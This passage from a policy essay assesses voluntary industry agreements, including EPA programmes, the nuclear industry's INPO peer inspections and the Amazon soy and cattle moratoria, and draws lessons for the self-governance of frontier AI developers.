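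In 2007 Vidovic and Neha Khanna (a different Khanna) re-examined the question with more industries and data up to 1995. According to Bi and Khanna, the benefit disappeared once the analysis accounted for members' cuts before the programme and the general downward trend. A 2006 study by Gamper-Rabindran left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals and found reductions in some industries but not in others. Bi and Khanna describe its results as mixed, but Vidovic and Khanna list it among the studies that found the programme ineffective.

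Excluding earlier cuts and banned chemicals does not always eliminate the effect, however. Innes and Sam (2008) controlled for trends over time and differences between industries and still found that members reduced their releases, both during the programme and in the three years after it closed. They also found that members received lighter regulatory scrutiny. The EPA had said that joining would not affect enforcement, and Arora and Cason had found some support for that, since eight of the 23 companies fined under the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1993 were members, and those eight received the highest fines. If Innes and Sam are right, members received a benefit that non-members did not, contrary to what the EPA had said.

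Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as a member. The EPA recognised a whole company even if only one of its plants took part. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, obtained records of which plants had committed individually. They studied 2,034 plants belonging to 197 publicly listed companies that had joined, and only 126 of the plants had made their own commitments. Between 1991 and 1995 those plants cut their releases by 46 percent and the others by 43 percent. After correcting for which plants signed, two of the three main versions of the analysis showed no significant effect of committing, and the third showed a reduction in releases.

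Bi and Khanna used similar records for 12,463 plants, including those of companies that never joined, and reached the opposite conclusion. In their example, a plant that released 109,000 pounds in 1990 would have released 39,000 in 1995 without the programme and 19,000 with it. Leaving out the ozone-depleting chemicals made the effect only slightly smaller. When they counted every plant of a member company as a member, as earlier researchers had done, the effect shrank to about a sixth of its original size. The published version, *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (2012), kept both findings.

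That example is hard to take at face value. In it, a member plant cuts its releases by more than 80 percent, but in a comparable sample that Vidovic and Khanna assembled, member plants cut theirs by 51 percent between 1991 and 1995 and other plants by 39 percent. When Vidovic and Khanna applied Bi and Khanna's method to their own data, they found a small increase in pollution rather than a decrease, significant only at the loosest conventional level, which makes Bi and Khanna's result a weak basis for policy.

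The negative result is also limited, because Vidovic and Khanna's main comparison is between plants whose owners had all joined. It mostly tests whether a plant's own signature mattered, and is much weaker evidence about whether the company's did, since a company could keep its pledge by cleaning up plants that had never written to the EPA. For companies, they report that members cut releases by 42 percent between 1991 and 1995 and non-members by 30 percent. Among listed companies, which are more similar to each other, the figures were 42 and 44 percent, so members no longer had an advantage.

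The 33/50 programme probably drew attention to 17 chemicals and may have hastened their decline everywhere. There is much weaker evidence that signing made a company cleaner than it would otherwise have been.

### Joining in the first year

An average across all members could also hide a difference between early and late joiners. Bi and Khanna separated plants that joined in 1991 from those that joined later, and found large extra reductions only in the first group. The later plants did no better than plants outside the programme, and this held for the fifteen chemicals not facing a ban.

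The early effect is too large to believe, since it amounts to an extra cut of more than half every year. The late group was also small, because nearly nine in ten members came from the two waves of companies that the EPA invited in 1991. The EPA also partly determined when companies joined, since it approached the biggest polluters first. On its own, this pattern would deserve little weight, but researchers found it again in a programme where the early and late groups were easier to tell apart.

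Climate Challenge was an agreement between the Department of Energy and the American electricity industry to limit greenhouse gas emissions. President Clinton had announced in 1993 that national emissions would return to their 1990 level by 2000, and his administration was considering tradable limits on emissions, which the utilities wanted to avoid. Their trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, helped to create the programme to show that regulation was unnecessary. The department openly encouraged this aim, stating that "an effective voluntary effort may negate the need for legislation or regulation". Maxwell and colleagues modelled this motive for voluntary action.

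The trade bodies signed a general memorandum in 1994, and individual utilities signed their own agreements from 1995. Each utility set its own target for 2000, reported to the department every year and could leave at any time. The department reviewed the reports but punished nobody for missing a target. By 2000 the department had 124 agreements, covering about 60 percent of the industry's 1990 carbon emissions.

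Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 utilities that produced 61 percent of US electricity between 1995 and 2000. About half of the investor-owned utilities never joined Climate Challenge, so the researchers could compare them with those that did. They classified utilities that enrolled at a ceremony in March 1995 as early joiners and those that signed afterwards as late joiners. The ceremony, attended by Vice President Al Gore, ended more than a year of negotiations over the programme's rules.

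As a group, members reduced their emissions no more than non-members did, and an earlier study of 50 large utilities had found the same for the first two years. But early joiners cut their emissions significantly more than non-members, while late joiners did not. Delmas and Montes-Sancho call the late joiners' conduct symbolic cooperation, meaning taking part without improving performance.

The two groups differed from the start. Early joiners faced more political pressure in their home states, depended more on regulators, had closer ties to the trade association and were more visible. They had also invested more in environmental improvements before the programme began. These utilities had good reason to put their cuts on record, because the department had suggested that the cuts might count as credits under a future law. They also had an interest in getting competitors to join, and needed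 real results to persuade them.

Late joiners wanted respectability. Nine months after the ceremony, a non-profit group put Virginia Power on its list of the country's worst polluters, partly because the company had not joined Climate Challenge. Signing was an easy way to stay off such a list. The early members had by then given the programme a good reputation, and a late joiner could benefit from it without doing the work. Such a member can harm the careful members more than a holdout does, because it devalues the label they are working to uphold.

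Calling the late joiners' participation "symbolic" is a judgement about motive, but the study measured emissions. A late joiner that tried to cut its emissions and failed would be classed with one that never tried. The early joiners might well have cut their emissions without signing, since they had already begun to invest and politicians in their states were pressing them. They had also helped to write the rules, and are unlikely to have written ones they expected to find difficult. The date of joining is therefore a useful sign of which members to trust, but it does not show that joining early made a company better. The same caution applies to the early signatories of the 2023 White House commitments.

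### The average across programmes

Climate Challenge and 33/50 were two of many voluntary programmes. The EPA alone has run more than 50. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs* (2014) lists reasons for joining that range from saving money to hiding poor performance. Researchers have properly evaluated only a few of these programmes. Janice Mazurek, who reviewed 33/50, an efficient-lighting programme and one that offered regulatory flexibility, concluded that poorly designed evaluations usually make it difficult to credit a voluntary programme with any environmental change.

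Results for federal programmes are mixed, as they are for 33/50, and do not support a single figure for the average benefit. Such a figure would also combine programmes with very different rules and reflect any selection effects the original studies failed to remove.

Evidence from one state programme is more encouraging. Ohio's Tox-Minus programme asked the state's largest emitters of toxic chemicals to make voluntary cuts. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (2016) found that participants reduced emissions covered by the Clean Air Act significantly more than non-participants did. Regulators were already watching those emissions, and the state could have turned to mandatory limits if emitters had not made the cuts voluntarily.

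## The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations: a programme every operator joined

Many American utilities stayed out of Climate Challenge, but every utility with a nuclear plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which is also voluntary and demands far more of its members. INPO inspects members' plants, grades them and reveals the grades to all the chief executives together.

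Utilities founded INPO after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Wallace (2011), a former nuclear executive, reports in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that companies later cancelled 100 planned plants and that none obtained a new licence for 32 years. Rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand also contributed, but owners concluded that one company's mistake could ruin the rest. This predicament gave Rees the title of *Hostages of Each Other*, his history of the period, which draws on more than a hundred interviews.

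The fear that an accident elsewhere could close a sound plant was reasonable. Germany phased out nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). American owners also had a direct financial stake in one another's safety, because every licence holder had to pay towards the damage if an accident exceeded the private insurance cover, as the blogger Aashish Reddy explains in an essay on AI liability.

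The utilities acted without federal direction. A presidential commission on the accident then endorsed INPO as a suitable body to set standards and evaluate plants, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). INPO began work in December 1979.

### Inspections, grades and insurance

*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011) gives the most detailed account of how INPO gets its members to meet its standards. The federal commission studied INPO as a model for offshore drilling. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years.

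An inspection team has about 20 people. A third are permanent INPO inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that one visit. They spend two weeks at the site and several more weeks on preparation and review. They watch operators handle simulated emergencies and examine maintenance, training and the way managers correct mistakes. INPO discourages box-ticking and does not write its reports as checklists, whereas Responsible Care's auditors mainly checked that a company had a management system. INPO matches industry salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect.

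INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Around 2010, about 40 percent of sites had a 1, slightly more had a 2, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4. Once a year INPO's president meets the chief executives privately and reveals every site's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it immediately. The others run similar plants, so they can recognise a poor excuse, and they may offer to lend staff. At dinner, with a larger audience, INPO names only the plants with a 1.

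Grades also affect the price of insurance. Utilities insure their plants against damage, decontamination costs and lost power through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer whose policyholders own it and share its losses. NEIL reviews the grades at least once a year and charges less for plants with better grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equivalent oversight. No utility had ever tried, and the oil spill commission expected NEIL's board to quickly discuss cancelling the cover of one that did. A utility needs this insurance whatever its competitors do, so the insurance works like the members-only benefit that brought all ten firms into the ten-firm game.

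The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, backs up INPO's programme with its own inspectors and the power to close a plant. INPO meets the NRC four times a year to discuss trends and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants, so a utility that ignores its peers can expect to hear from the NRC.

### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a hard test of these arrangements. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a letter to Philadelphia Electric's board, which Austin (1988) forwarded to the NRC for the company. INPO's inspectors found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later they gave the plant a 5, and Pate wrote that its standards were "unacceptably low". Managers were defensive, so he wrote again, sent a team to check on progress and met the top executives privately.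 In late 1986 the grade improved to 4.

The plant kept operating throughout. The oil spill commission reports that a rating of 5 triggers a shutdown, but it evidently did not in 1986. Insurance did not force a change either. The insurer, NEIL, had required the company to let INPO send it every evaluation report, so it presumably knew about the problems.

The NRC was also pressing the company. In June 1986 it proposed a $200,000 penalty for a series of errors by licensed operators, and the NRC's senior official wrote to the company's chief executive. In November the NRC's chairman met him privately. On March 24, 1987, the NRC received information that operators had been sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the one reactor still running to shut down within 36 hours, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987).

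The information came from six General Electric engineers whom the company had hired on contract to make its operators more professional. They went to the NRC after complaining to managers without success. INPO had known for two years that the plant was badly run, but it learned how bad the night shifts were only after the shutdown.

INPO pushed much harder from then on. At the request of the company's chief executive, it formed a panel of five industry people to advise on the recovery. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the board that the company's approach to running nuclear plants had not changed and probably would not. INPO gave the plant another 5 in September. When INPO's team presented the findings, the chief executive asked why they were telling him all this when he had just reorganised the company. In December the company at first refused to show INPO its internal investigation.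 Pate insisted, and INPO found interviews describing one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

In his letter of January 1988, he blamed headquarters. He wrote that operators and the plant manager had lost their jobs, but that apparently nobody in the corporate organisation had been held accountable. He asked the company to send the letter to NEIL, to the plant's co-owners and to the NRC, whose permission it needed to restart the plant. Meanwhile, the NRC's staff proposed action against the company and the shift operators (Stello, 1988, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*). The company's leaders left that year, and the oil spill commission credits INPO with helping to bring this about.

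The NRC voted to allow a restart in April 1989. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, the largest the NRC had ever imposed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

So peers did act against a persistent poor performer, and went further than the chemical association, which never expelled a member from Responsible Care. But the executives lost their posts more than three years after INPO's first warning, and only after the regulator had closed the plant. INPO had given its lowest grade more than a year before the shutdown, but its private pressure was too weak to make the company fix the problem.

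### Why the safety record is hard to credit to INPO

The United States has not had another nuclear accident like Three Mile Island. Wallace counts 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) before 1979 without a major event. Roughly a hundred reactors have run for more than four decades since, which adds at least 4,000. If the risk had stayed constant, a single accident in those 4,400 reactor-years would have had about a 9 percent chance of falling in the first 400. This is weak evidence that plants became safer, and it is weaker still because utilities founded INPO in response to the accident, so the accident had to fall in the "before" period.

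Unplanned shutdowns are a better measure because they happen much more often. Camacho cites research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. Recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, according to Jeff Place, an INPO vice president. Utilities therefore had a strong reason to prevent shutdowns even without INPO.

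Federal regulation tightened in the same years. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes more rules and stricter enforcement after the accident, until Congress began to push back in the 1990s. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* treats the industry's reforms and the NRC's as parallel efforts and gives the NRC some of the credit. Having every operator in the programme is good for safety, but it means researchers cannot separate the programme's effect from that of regulation by comparing members with non-members.

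INPO probably made plants safer, though nobody has isolated the size of its effect. It gave no site a 5 between the late 1980s and the oil spill commission's report, which suggests that the worst plants improved. But the grades are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether INPO applied the same standard throughout. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's reviews are far more intrusive than the NRC's and that today's safety would not be possible without them. He is well placed to judge, though he has also used the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer federal inspections.

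### Few owners, captive customers and new holdouts

Secrecy is part of how INPO works. Managers are more likely to admit mistakes to visiting peers if the report will not reach a newspaper or a court. But secrecy also means that people who live near a plant do not learn its grade.

The small number of owners also helped, since 26 chief executives could meet in one room and keep track of each other's promises. Most utilities in the 1980s were local monopolies, so they had little business to lose to one another, and no foreign reactor operator could sell electricity to households in Philadelphia. Displacement, which makes the ten-firm agreement so easy to block, was therefore close to zero. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes an Exelon employee spending a week advising operators at a plant owned by its competitor Entergy, even after some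 American electricity markets had opened to competition.

The oil spill commission warned against copying the nuclear industry's self-policing without also having a regulator. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, during the financial crisis.

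INPO now has potential holdouts among the dozens of companies, many founded by technology entrepreneurs, that want to build new kinds of reactor. Camacho reported that in April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot scheme had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join, while an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit to rules that INPO had developed around much larger plants. In July 2026, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as an operating member.

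Most of these companies do not yet run a plant, so they have no grade to protect. More may join when they need insurance, because insurers consult INPO's standards. Until then, an accident at a start-up outside INPO could harm INPO's member utilities.

### An INPO for AI

Writers on AI policy have often compared AI with nuclear power. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warned that one large AI disaster could set back the whole industry, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj borrows Rees's image of hostages and urges AI companies to regulate themselves as the nuclear industry did. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons from nuclear power and aviation for bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, and addresses some of its recommendations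 to national regulators as well as to industry.

In September 2026 OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the plan to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. The law requires most brokerage firms to belong to that authority, so they cannot hold out, as AI companies could if they were free to ignore the new body.

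*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier developers own a mutual insurer, which would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has a commercial interest, but his earlier article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concedes that such an insurer is unlikely to form unless the government makes developers buy insurance against catastrophes. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would have frontier developers share liability for a disaster that the responsible firm could not pay for, which would give each a reason to watch the others. Nuclear operators already have a similar obligation.

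Critics doubt that the companies can do this by themselves. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that somebody has to make sure the labs' decisions serve the public interest. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to private inspectors chosen by the developers because such inspectors lose nothing if they approve a dangerous model, whereas an insurer would have to pay for the damage.

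AI developers share only some of the conditions that helped INPO:

| Condition | Nuclear utilities | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| One firm's accident harms the others | Yes | Probably, though no disaster on that scale has tested it |
| Few owners | 26 around 2010 | Yes, fewer still |
| Rivals cannot easily take customers | Largely true in the 1980s | No, and some rivals are abroad |
| An insurer expects membership | Yes | No |
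| A federal regulator licenses operators and can close them | Yes | No |

The missing conditions matter most when a company resists. At Peach Bottom, Pate could appeal to an insurer, to co-owners and to a regulator that had already closed the plant. The head of an AI institute who gave a developer the lowest grade would have to rely mainly on disapproval from the developer's competitors, which would gain customers if the developer slowed down.

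Peer inspection would also be harder to arrange. A utility loses little when a visitor from another plant sees how it trains its operators, but an AI developer's methods for training models are among its most valuable secrets. An AI institute could rely on permanent staff instead of borrowing engineers from rivals, but it would then have to match the salaries of frontier labs, as INPO matches those of the utilities.

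## Soy and cattle agreements in the Amazon: what buyers outside the agreement did

Nuclear utilities in the 1980s had little business to lose to companies outside INPO. In the Brazilian Amazon, however, a farmer whose soy or cattle one buyer refuses may find another who doesn't ask where they came from. Soy traders promised in 2006 to stop buying from newly cleared land, and slaughterhouses made a similar promise in 2009. The success of both agreements depended on how many buyers would still accept what the signatories refused.

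The soy agreement began with a May 2006 campaign report in which Greenpeace linked three American traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to the clearing of millions of hectares of Amazon forest. By July, two trade associations had announced the Soy Moratorium, a two-year ban on buying soy from newly cleared land in the Amazon. Their members handled 90 percent of Amazon soy, according to *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020). The traders kept renewing the ban and in 2016 made it indefinite. They also moved the cut-off date for clearing from July 2006 to July 2008.

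A working group of traders, campaigners and government agencies enforced the ban. Each year it compared maps of soy fields with the government's satellite maps of deforestation, then used field visits and a public register of farm boundaries to identify and list the farms responsible. Every trader had to check the list before buying. The group generally monitored only municipalities with more than 5,000 hectares of soy, but the monitored area was equivalent to 98 percent of the soy area in the 2018–19 season, according to Rausch, in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium*.

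The cattle agreements came in two versions. In 2009 federal prosecutors in the state of Pará sued ranchers who had cleared forest illegally and the slaughterhouses that bought from them. Slaughterhouse companies responded by signing legally binding agreements to refuse cattle from ranches with illegal clearing. That October the four largest meatpackers, JBS, Marfrig, Minerva and Bertin, also promised Greenpeace they would refuse cattle from any newly cleared ranch, even if the clearing was legal. *Did Ranchers and Slaughterhouses Respond to Zero-Deforestation Agreements in the Brazilian Amazon?* (Gibbs, Munger and colleagues, 2015) describes both versions and how they worked in the early years.

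| | Soy Moratorium | Cattle agreements, early years |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Traders buying about 90% of Amazon soy | Two-thirds of federally inspected slaughterhouses; the companies with monitoring systems bought from ranches selling about half the cattle |
| Monitoring | One list of violating farms for all traders | Each large meatpacker checked the ranches that sold to it directly |
| Penalty for the supplier | All member traders refused the farm's soy | Slaughterhouses that detected the clearing refused the ranch's cattle |

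### How much forest the moratorium saved

Mongabay's *Brazil's soy moratorium dramatically reduced Amazon deforestation* (2015) reported that 30 percent of the growth in soy area came from clearing forest before the moratorium, and about 1 percent afterwards. These figures alone do not show that the moratorium saved any forest, because soy farmers could have planted on old pasture and pushed ranchers into the forest. The government was also cracking down on deforestation, which fell by 84 percent in the Brazilian Amazon between 2004 and 2012.

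Nearly every trader joined the moratorium, so Heilmayr and colleagues compared places because researchers could not compare members with outsiders. The moratorium applied only to soy grown in the Amazon, so it should have had the most effect on Amazon forest on land suited to soy. It did not cover the Cerrado, a neighbouring savanna region, even though some states and municipalities lie partly in both regions.

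The researchers sampled 279,360 forested points on both sides of the boundary. They took the change in deforestation after 2006 on Amazon land suited to soy and subtracted the change on Amazon land unsuited to soy, to remove the effect of policies that protected the whole forest. They then subtracted the same difference in the Cerrado, to remove the effect of anything that changed the appeal of soy land in both regions, such as a fall in soy prices.

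The remaining reduction was 0.66 percentage points in the share of forest cleared each year, with a margin of error of 0.32. Over the first decade, this spared about 18,000 square kilometres of forest, give or take 9,000, or 35 percent less clearing than without the moratorium. Deforestation rates in the areas compared had moved in parallel before 2006, which makes the estimate fairly convincing.

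The yearly rate of clearing on this land fell by 2.6 percentage points in total, and the moratorium accounted for a quarter of that. A simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated its effect by a factor of four.

Enforcement also mattered. In the states of Mato Grosso and Pará, the researchers found no significant reduction where the working group did not monitor and farms were not on the public register. Where the group monitored and farms were registered, the reduction was 1.53 percentage points a year. The traders' threat to refuse soy therefore seems to have worked only where they could find out who had cleared the land, and they relied on government satellites and records for this.

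Some clearing may have moved elsewhere instead of stopping. Heilmayr and colleagues looked for displaced clearing just across the Cerrado boundary, in unmonitored parts of the Amazon and on land cleared for other uses. They found no significant increase in any of these places, but could not rule out displacement to more distant ones. Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*, estimated that clearing elsewhere in Brazil cancels 43 to 50 percent of the forest saved by soy policies of this kind, and that clearing abroad cancels less than 3 percent.

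If that share applied to the moratorium, the net saving would be roughly 9,000 to 10,000 square kilometres instead of 18,000. This is a rough guide because Villoria and colleagues included policies that companies had proposed but not adopted. The two studies are compatible, since small increases in deforestation spread across all of Brazil would be hard to detect near the boundary.

### Two ways round the cattle agreements

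JBS, the largest meatpacker, did change its buying. Gibbs, Munger and colleagues studied nearly 55,000 purchases by four JBS slaughterhouses in southeastern Pará between October 2008 and December 2013. The share of supplying ranches with recent deforestation fell from 36 percent in 2009 to 4 percent in 2013.

Deforestation was falling across the region, so the researchers also tested whether clearing affected JBS's choice of suppliers. They followed the same ranches over time and controlled for changes that affected all of them in a given year. Before the agreements, recent clearing did not significantly affect whether JBS bought from a ranch. By 2013, recent clearing cut the chance of a purchase by about half.

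Ranchers also responded, by joining the public register of ranches. State law had required them to join since 2006, but when the meatpackers signed with Greenpeace, only 2 percent of JBS's purchases came from registered ranches. By the end of 2013, 96 percent did. Of the 56 suppliers the researchers interviewed, 85 percent said they had registered in order to sell to JBS.

Ranches that began supplying JBS after the agreements also reduced their clearing more than ranches that had stopped supplying it. This is weaker evidence because JBS was by then choosing ranches that had not cleared forest, so at least part of the difference is probably a selection effect.

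*Forest conservation effects of Brazil's zero deforestation cattle agreements undermined by leakage* (Alix-Garcia and Gibbs, 2017) examines whether more forest survived because of the agreements. Companies signed at different times, and signatories also bought slaughterhouses from other companies, which brought the surrounding ranches under an agreement. The study uses these changes in Mato Grosso and Pará to estimate the effect on nearby forest. It finds no effect on average by the end of 2014 and attributes this to leakage, the usual term for displacement in research on forests.

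Ranchers could get around the agreements by selling to a different slaughterhouse. A third of the federally inspected slaughterhouses had not signed, and when Gibbs, Munger and colleagues did their research, JBS, Marfrig and Minerva were the only signatories with systems for detecting deforestation. A ranch that JBS refused could therefore sell to a slaughterhouse that had not signed, or to a signatory that had promised to block such cattle but had no system for identifying them.

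The other way was to move the animals through a compliant ranch first. Cattle in the Brazilian Amazon typically pass through three farms before slaughter, and the meatpackers routinely checked only the last one. A rancher could clear forest, raise calves there and sell them to a neighbour with a clean record, who would fatten them and sell them to JBS. A rancher who owned two properties could keep cattle on both and list only the clean one on the sales documents. The agreements covered indirect suppliers, but for more than a decade the companies did not check them.

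Gibbs, Skidmore and colleagues, in *Brazil's cattle supply chain is contaminated with deforestation on indirect and unlisted suppliers*, matched records of four million cattle movements between 2013 and 2018 to maps of ranches. They found that 81 percent of the deforestation in signatories' supply chains was on properties that no company monitored. A typical direct supplier bought cattle from six other ranches a year, and a large one from more than 20. Counting these purchases raised the number of cattle linked to deforestation fivefold.

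The true share on unmonitored land may be higher still, because the researchers could map 64 percent of direct suppliers but only 38 percent of indirect ones. They also found that 88 percent of the ranches they mapped had supplied a signatory at some point, directly or through one other ranch. So relatively few ranches had to depend entirely on buyers outside the agreements, and cattle from cleared land could still reach the signatories.

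### Why the soy traders did better

Heilmayr and colleagues credit part of the moratorium's success to the traders' 90 percent share of the market. A farmer considering clearing forest for soy could expect almost every buyer to refuse the crop. Members also used a shared list, so none could win business by checking less carefully than the others.

Market share cannot fully explain why most farmers complied. The working group found that farmers had planted 64,316 hectares of soy in violation of the ban, about 1.4 percent of the Amazon's soy. Traders outside the moratorium handled about 10 percent, so in principle they could have bought seven times as much soy grown in violation of the ban.

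The size of the penalty probably helped the moratorium succeed. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) lists rules that applied to whole properties among the reasons. A farmer with 1,000 hectares of old fields who planted soy on 50 newly cleared hectares risked losing most buyers for all 1,050. The ban on that land also had no end date, whereas a farmer who broke Brazil's forest law could often settle the violation later.

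Soy is also easier to track than cattle, because a field stays in one place and is visible by satellite, while a calf may change owners twice. Comparing the two industries therefore cannot isolate the effect of having few buyers. Better evidence comes from within the cattle industry. Gibbs, Skidmore and colleagues cite 2023 research by Levy and colleagues that found modest reductions in deforestation where the large meatpackers had a high market share. Even in those areas, the companies checked only their direct suppliers.

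The prosecutors' cattle agreements were legally binding, unlike the soy moratorium, but that did not make up for these weaknesses. A binding promise to refuse a ranch's cattle achieves little if those cattle can still reach the buyer through a neighboring ranch.

### The cartel case

The traders' large market share made the moratorium effective but also left it open to challenge under competition law. Brazilian law requires landowners in the Amazon to keep 80 percent of their land as forest and lets them clear the rest. The moratorium also excluded soy from legally cleared land, and farmers' groups objected that the traders had no right to overrule the law.

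In AgriBrasilis' *Soy Moratorium Restricts Market Access for Those Complying With the Forest Code* (2026), a lawyer for Famato, the farm federation of Mato Grosso, accepted that a company can set its own purchasing policy. But he objected that when companies with a large share of the market adopt the same policy together, it becomes a condition for selling at all.

Brazil's competition authority, CADE, investigated whether the traders had acted as a cartel. It labelled the pact "anticompetitive" in 2025, according to *Revive Brazil's soy moratorium* (de Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner, 2026). In late September 2025, CADE ordered the agreement suspended from January 1, 2026, according to Wikipedia's article *Amazon Soy Moratorium*. The case then went on hold while the Supreme Court considered related lawsuits.

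Rausch, Reis and colleagues defend the traders. They found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received in areas under the moratorium and in nearby areas outside it, which counts against price-fixing. They also estimate that the moratorium excluded only about 739,000 hectares of legally cleared land suitable for soy, while soy farmers could expand onto 1.7 million hectares of eligible land on their own farms.

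The price evidence does not fully rebut the complaint, because a joint refusal to buy can hurt the farmers it excludes without changing the price that others receive. The article was also written by people with a stake in the dispute. One works for WWF-Brazil, which belonged to the moratorium's working group and took part in the court case, as did Greenpeace Brazil.

AI developers could face the same difficulty. Suppose the companies that train most frontier models agreed to delay any model that failed a safety test, or to refuse customers without adequate safeguards. Each additional member would improve coverage but also leave customers with fewer alternatives and give a competition authority more reason to investigate. A company that adopted the same rule alone would face less legal risk, but it could lose customers to its rivals. The Brazilian dispute does not settle how American or European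 law would treat such an agreement. An agreement only to share test results would also raise different legal questions from an agreement to withhold a product.

### Taxes on membership

State tax laws did more immediate damage to the moratorium. In late 2024 Mato Grosso, which grows about 29 percent of Brazil's soy, passed a law withdrawing tax incentives from companies that joined agreements stricter than legally required. The Supreme Court suspended the law, but in April 2025 the judge in charge of the case, Flávio Dino, partly reversed the suspension and allowed the tax clause to take effect on January 1, 2026, according to a vote in STF's *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT* (2025).

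That month ABIOVE, the association for most of the large traders, announced that it was leaving. Its members include Cargill, ADM, Bunge, Louis Dreyfus and COFCO. Amaggi and Glencore, which ABIOVE does not represent, also left. ABIOVE said that individual companies could stay if they gave up the tax breaks, but by July the moratorium's website listed no signatories, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026). Repórter Brasil's *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF* (2026) attributes the departure of ADM, Bunge and Cargill to fear of losing state incentives worth billions. Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's agribusiness giants quit soy moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026) reported that the governor of Mato Grosso called ABIOVE's decision a "victory".

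The tax laws do the opposite of a members-only benefit, because only members pay. In the ten-firm game, a tax of 10 on each member would raise the smallest viable group from four firms to seven. With a tax above 20, even a group of all ten would lose money. The moratorium had survived for almost two decades with some traders outside it, but its members left within weeks of a government making membership expensive.

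On August 12, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the moratorium was constitutional and ended the court and administrative cases against it. It also upheld the tax laws of the states of Mato Grosso and Rondônia. Dino, whose opinion prevailed, reasoned that companies may choose whose soy they buy and states may choose whom they subsidise. *STF valida moratória da soja, mas mantém restrições* (Macia, 2026) reports that three of the judges thought the court should have left the moratorium's validity to CADE. Famato's lawyer said that the ruling was still open to appeal and did not necessarily protect companies' future conduct.

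The ruling removed much of the legal threat, but companies still had a financial reason to leave. ABIOVE welcomed the ruling while referring to the moratorium in the past tense, as Sá Pessoa (2026) noted in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium*. At the end of November, Garattoni (2026) still described the pact as abandoned in *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia*. The moratorium is therefore lawful but defunct in practice.

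Rausch, Reis and colleagues expect the end of the moratorium to cause an extra 1.4 million hectares (±0.67 million) of deforestation over ten years. They based this projection on the moratorium's earlier effect and did not account for recent changes such as the growth of biofuel production in the Amazon. In the Supreme Court case, a farm lobby used a report claiming that the moratorium never reduced deforestation, but experts told Repórter Brasil that the report's methods were flawed.

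Foreign governments may give the traders a reason to return to a joint standard. In June 2026 the United States Trade Representative cited Mato Grosso's law in a decision supporting a 25 percent tariff against Brazil. Most of the companies that left still have their own public commitments to reduce deforestation. Rausch and colleagues doubt that these can replace the moratorium, because each company would have to do its own monitoring, and farmers who clear forest could sell to whichever buyer checks least.

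## The 2023 White House commitments: sixteen signatories scored

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House. Nobody arranged a check comparable to the satellite maps that soy traders could use to see which farms had broken their agreement. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

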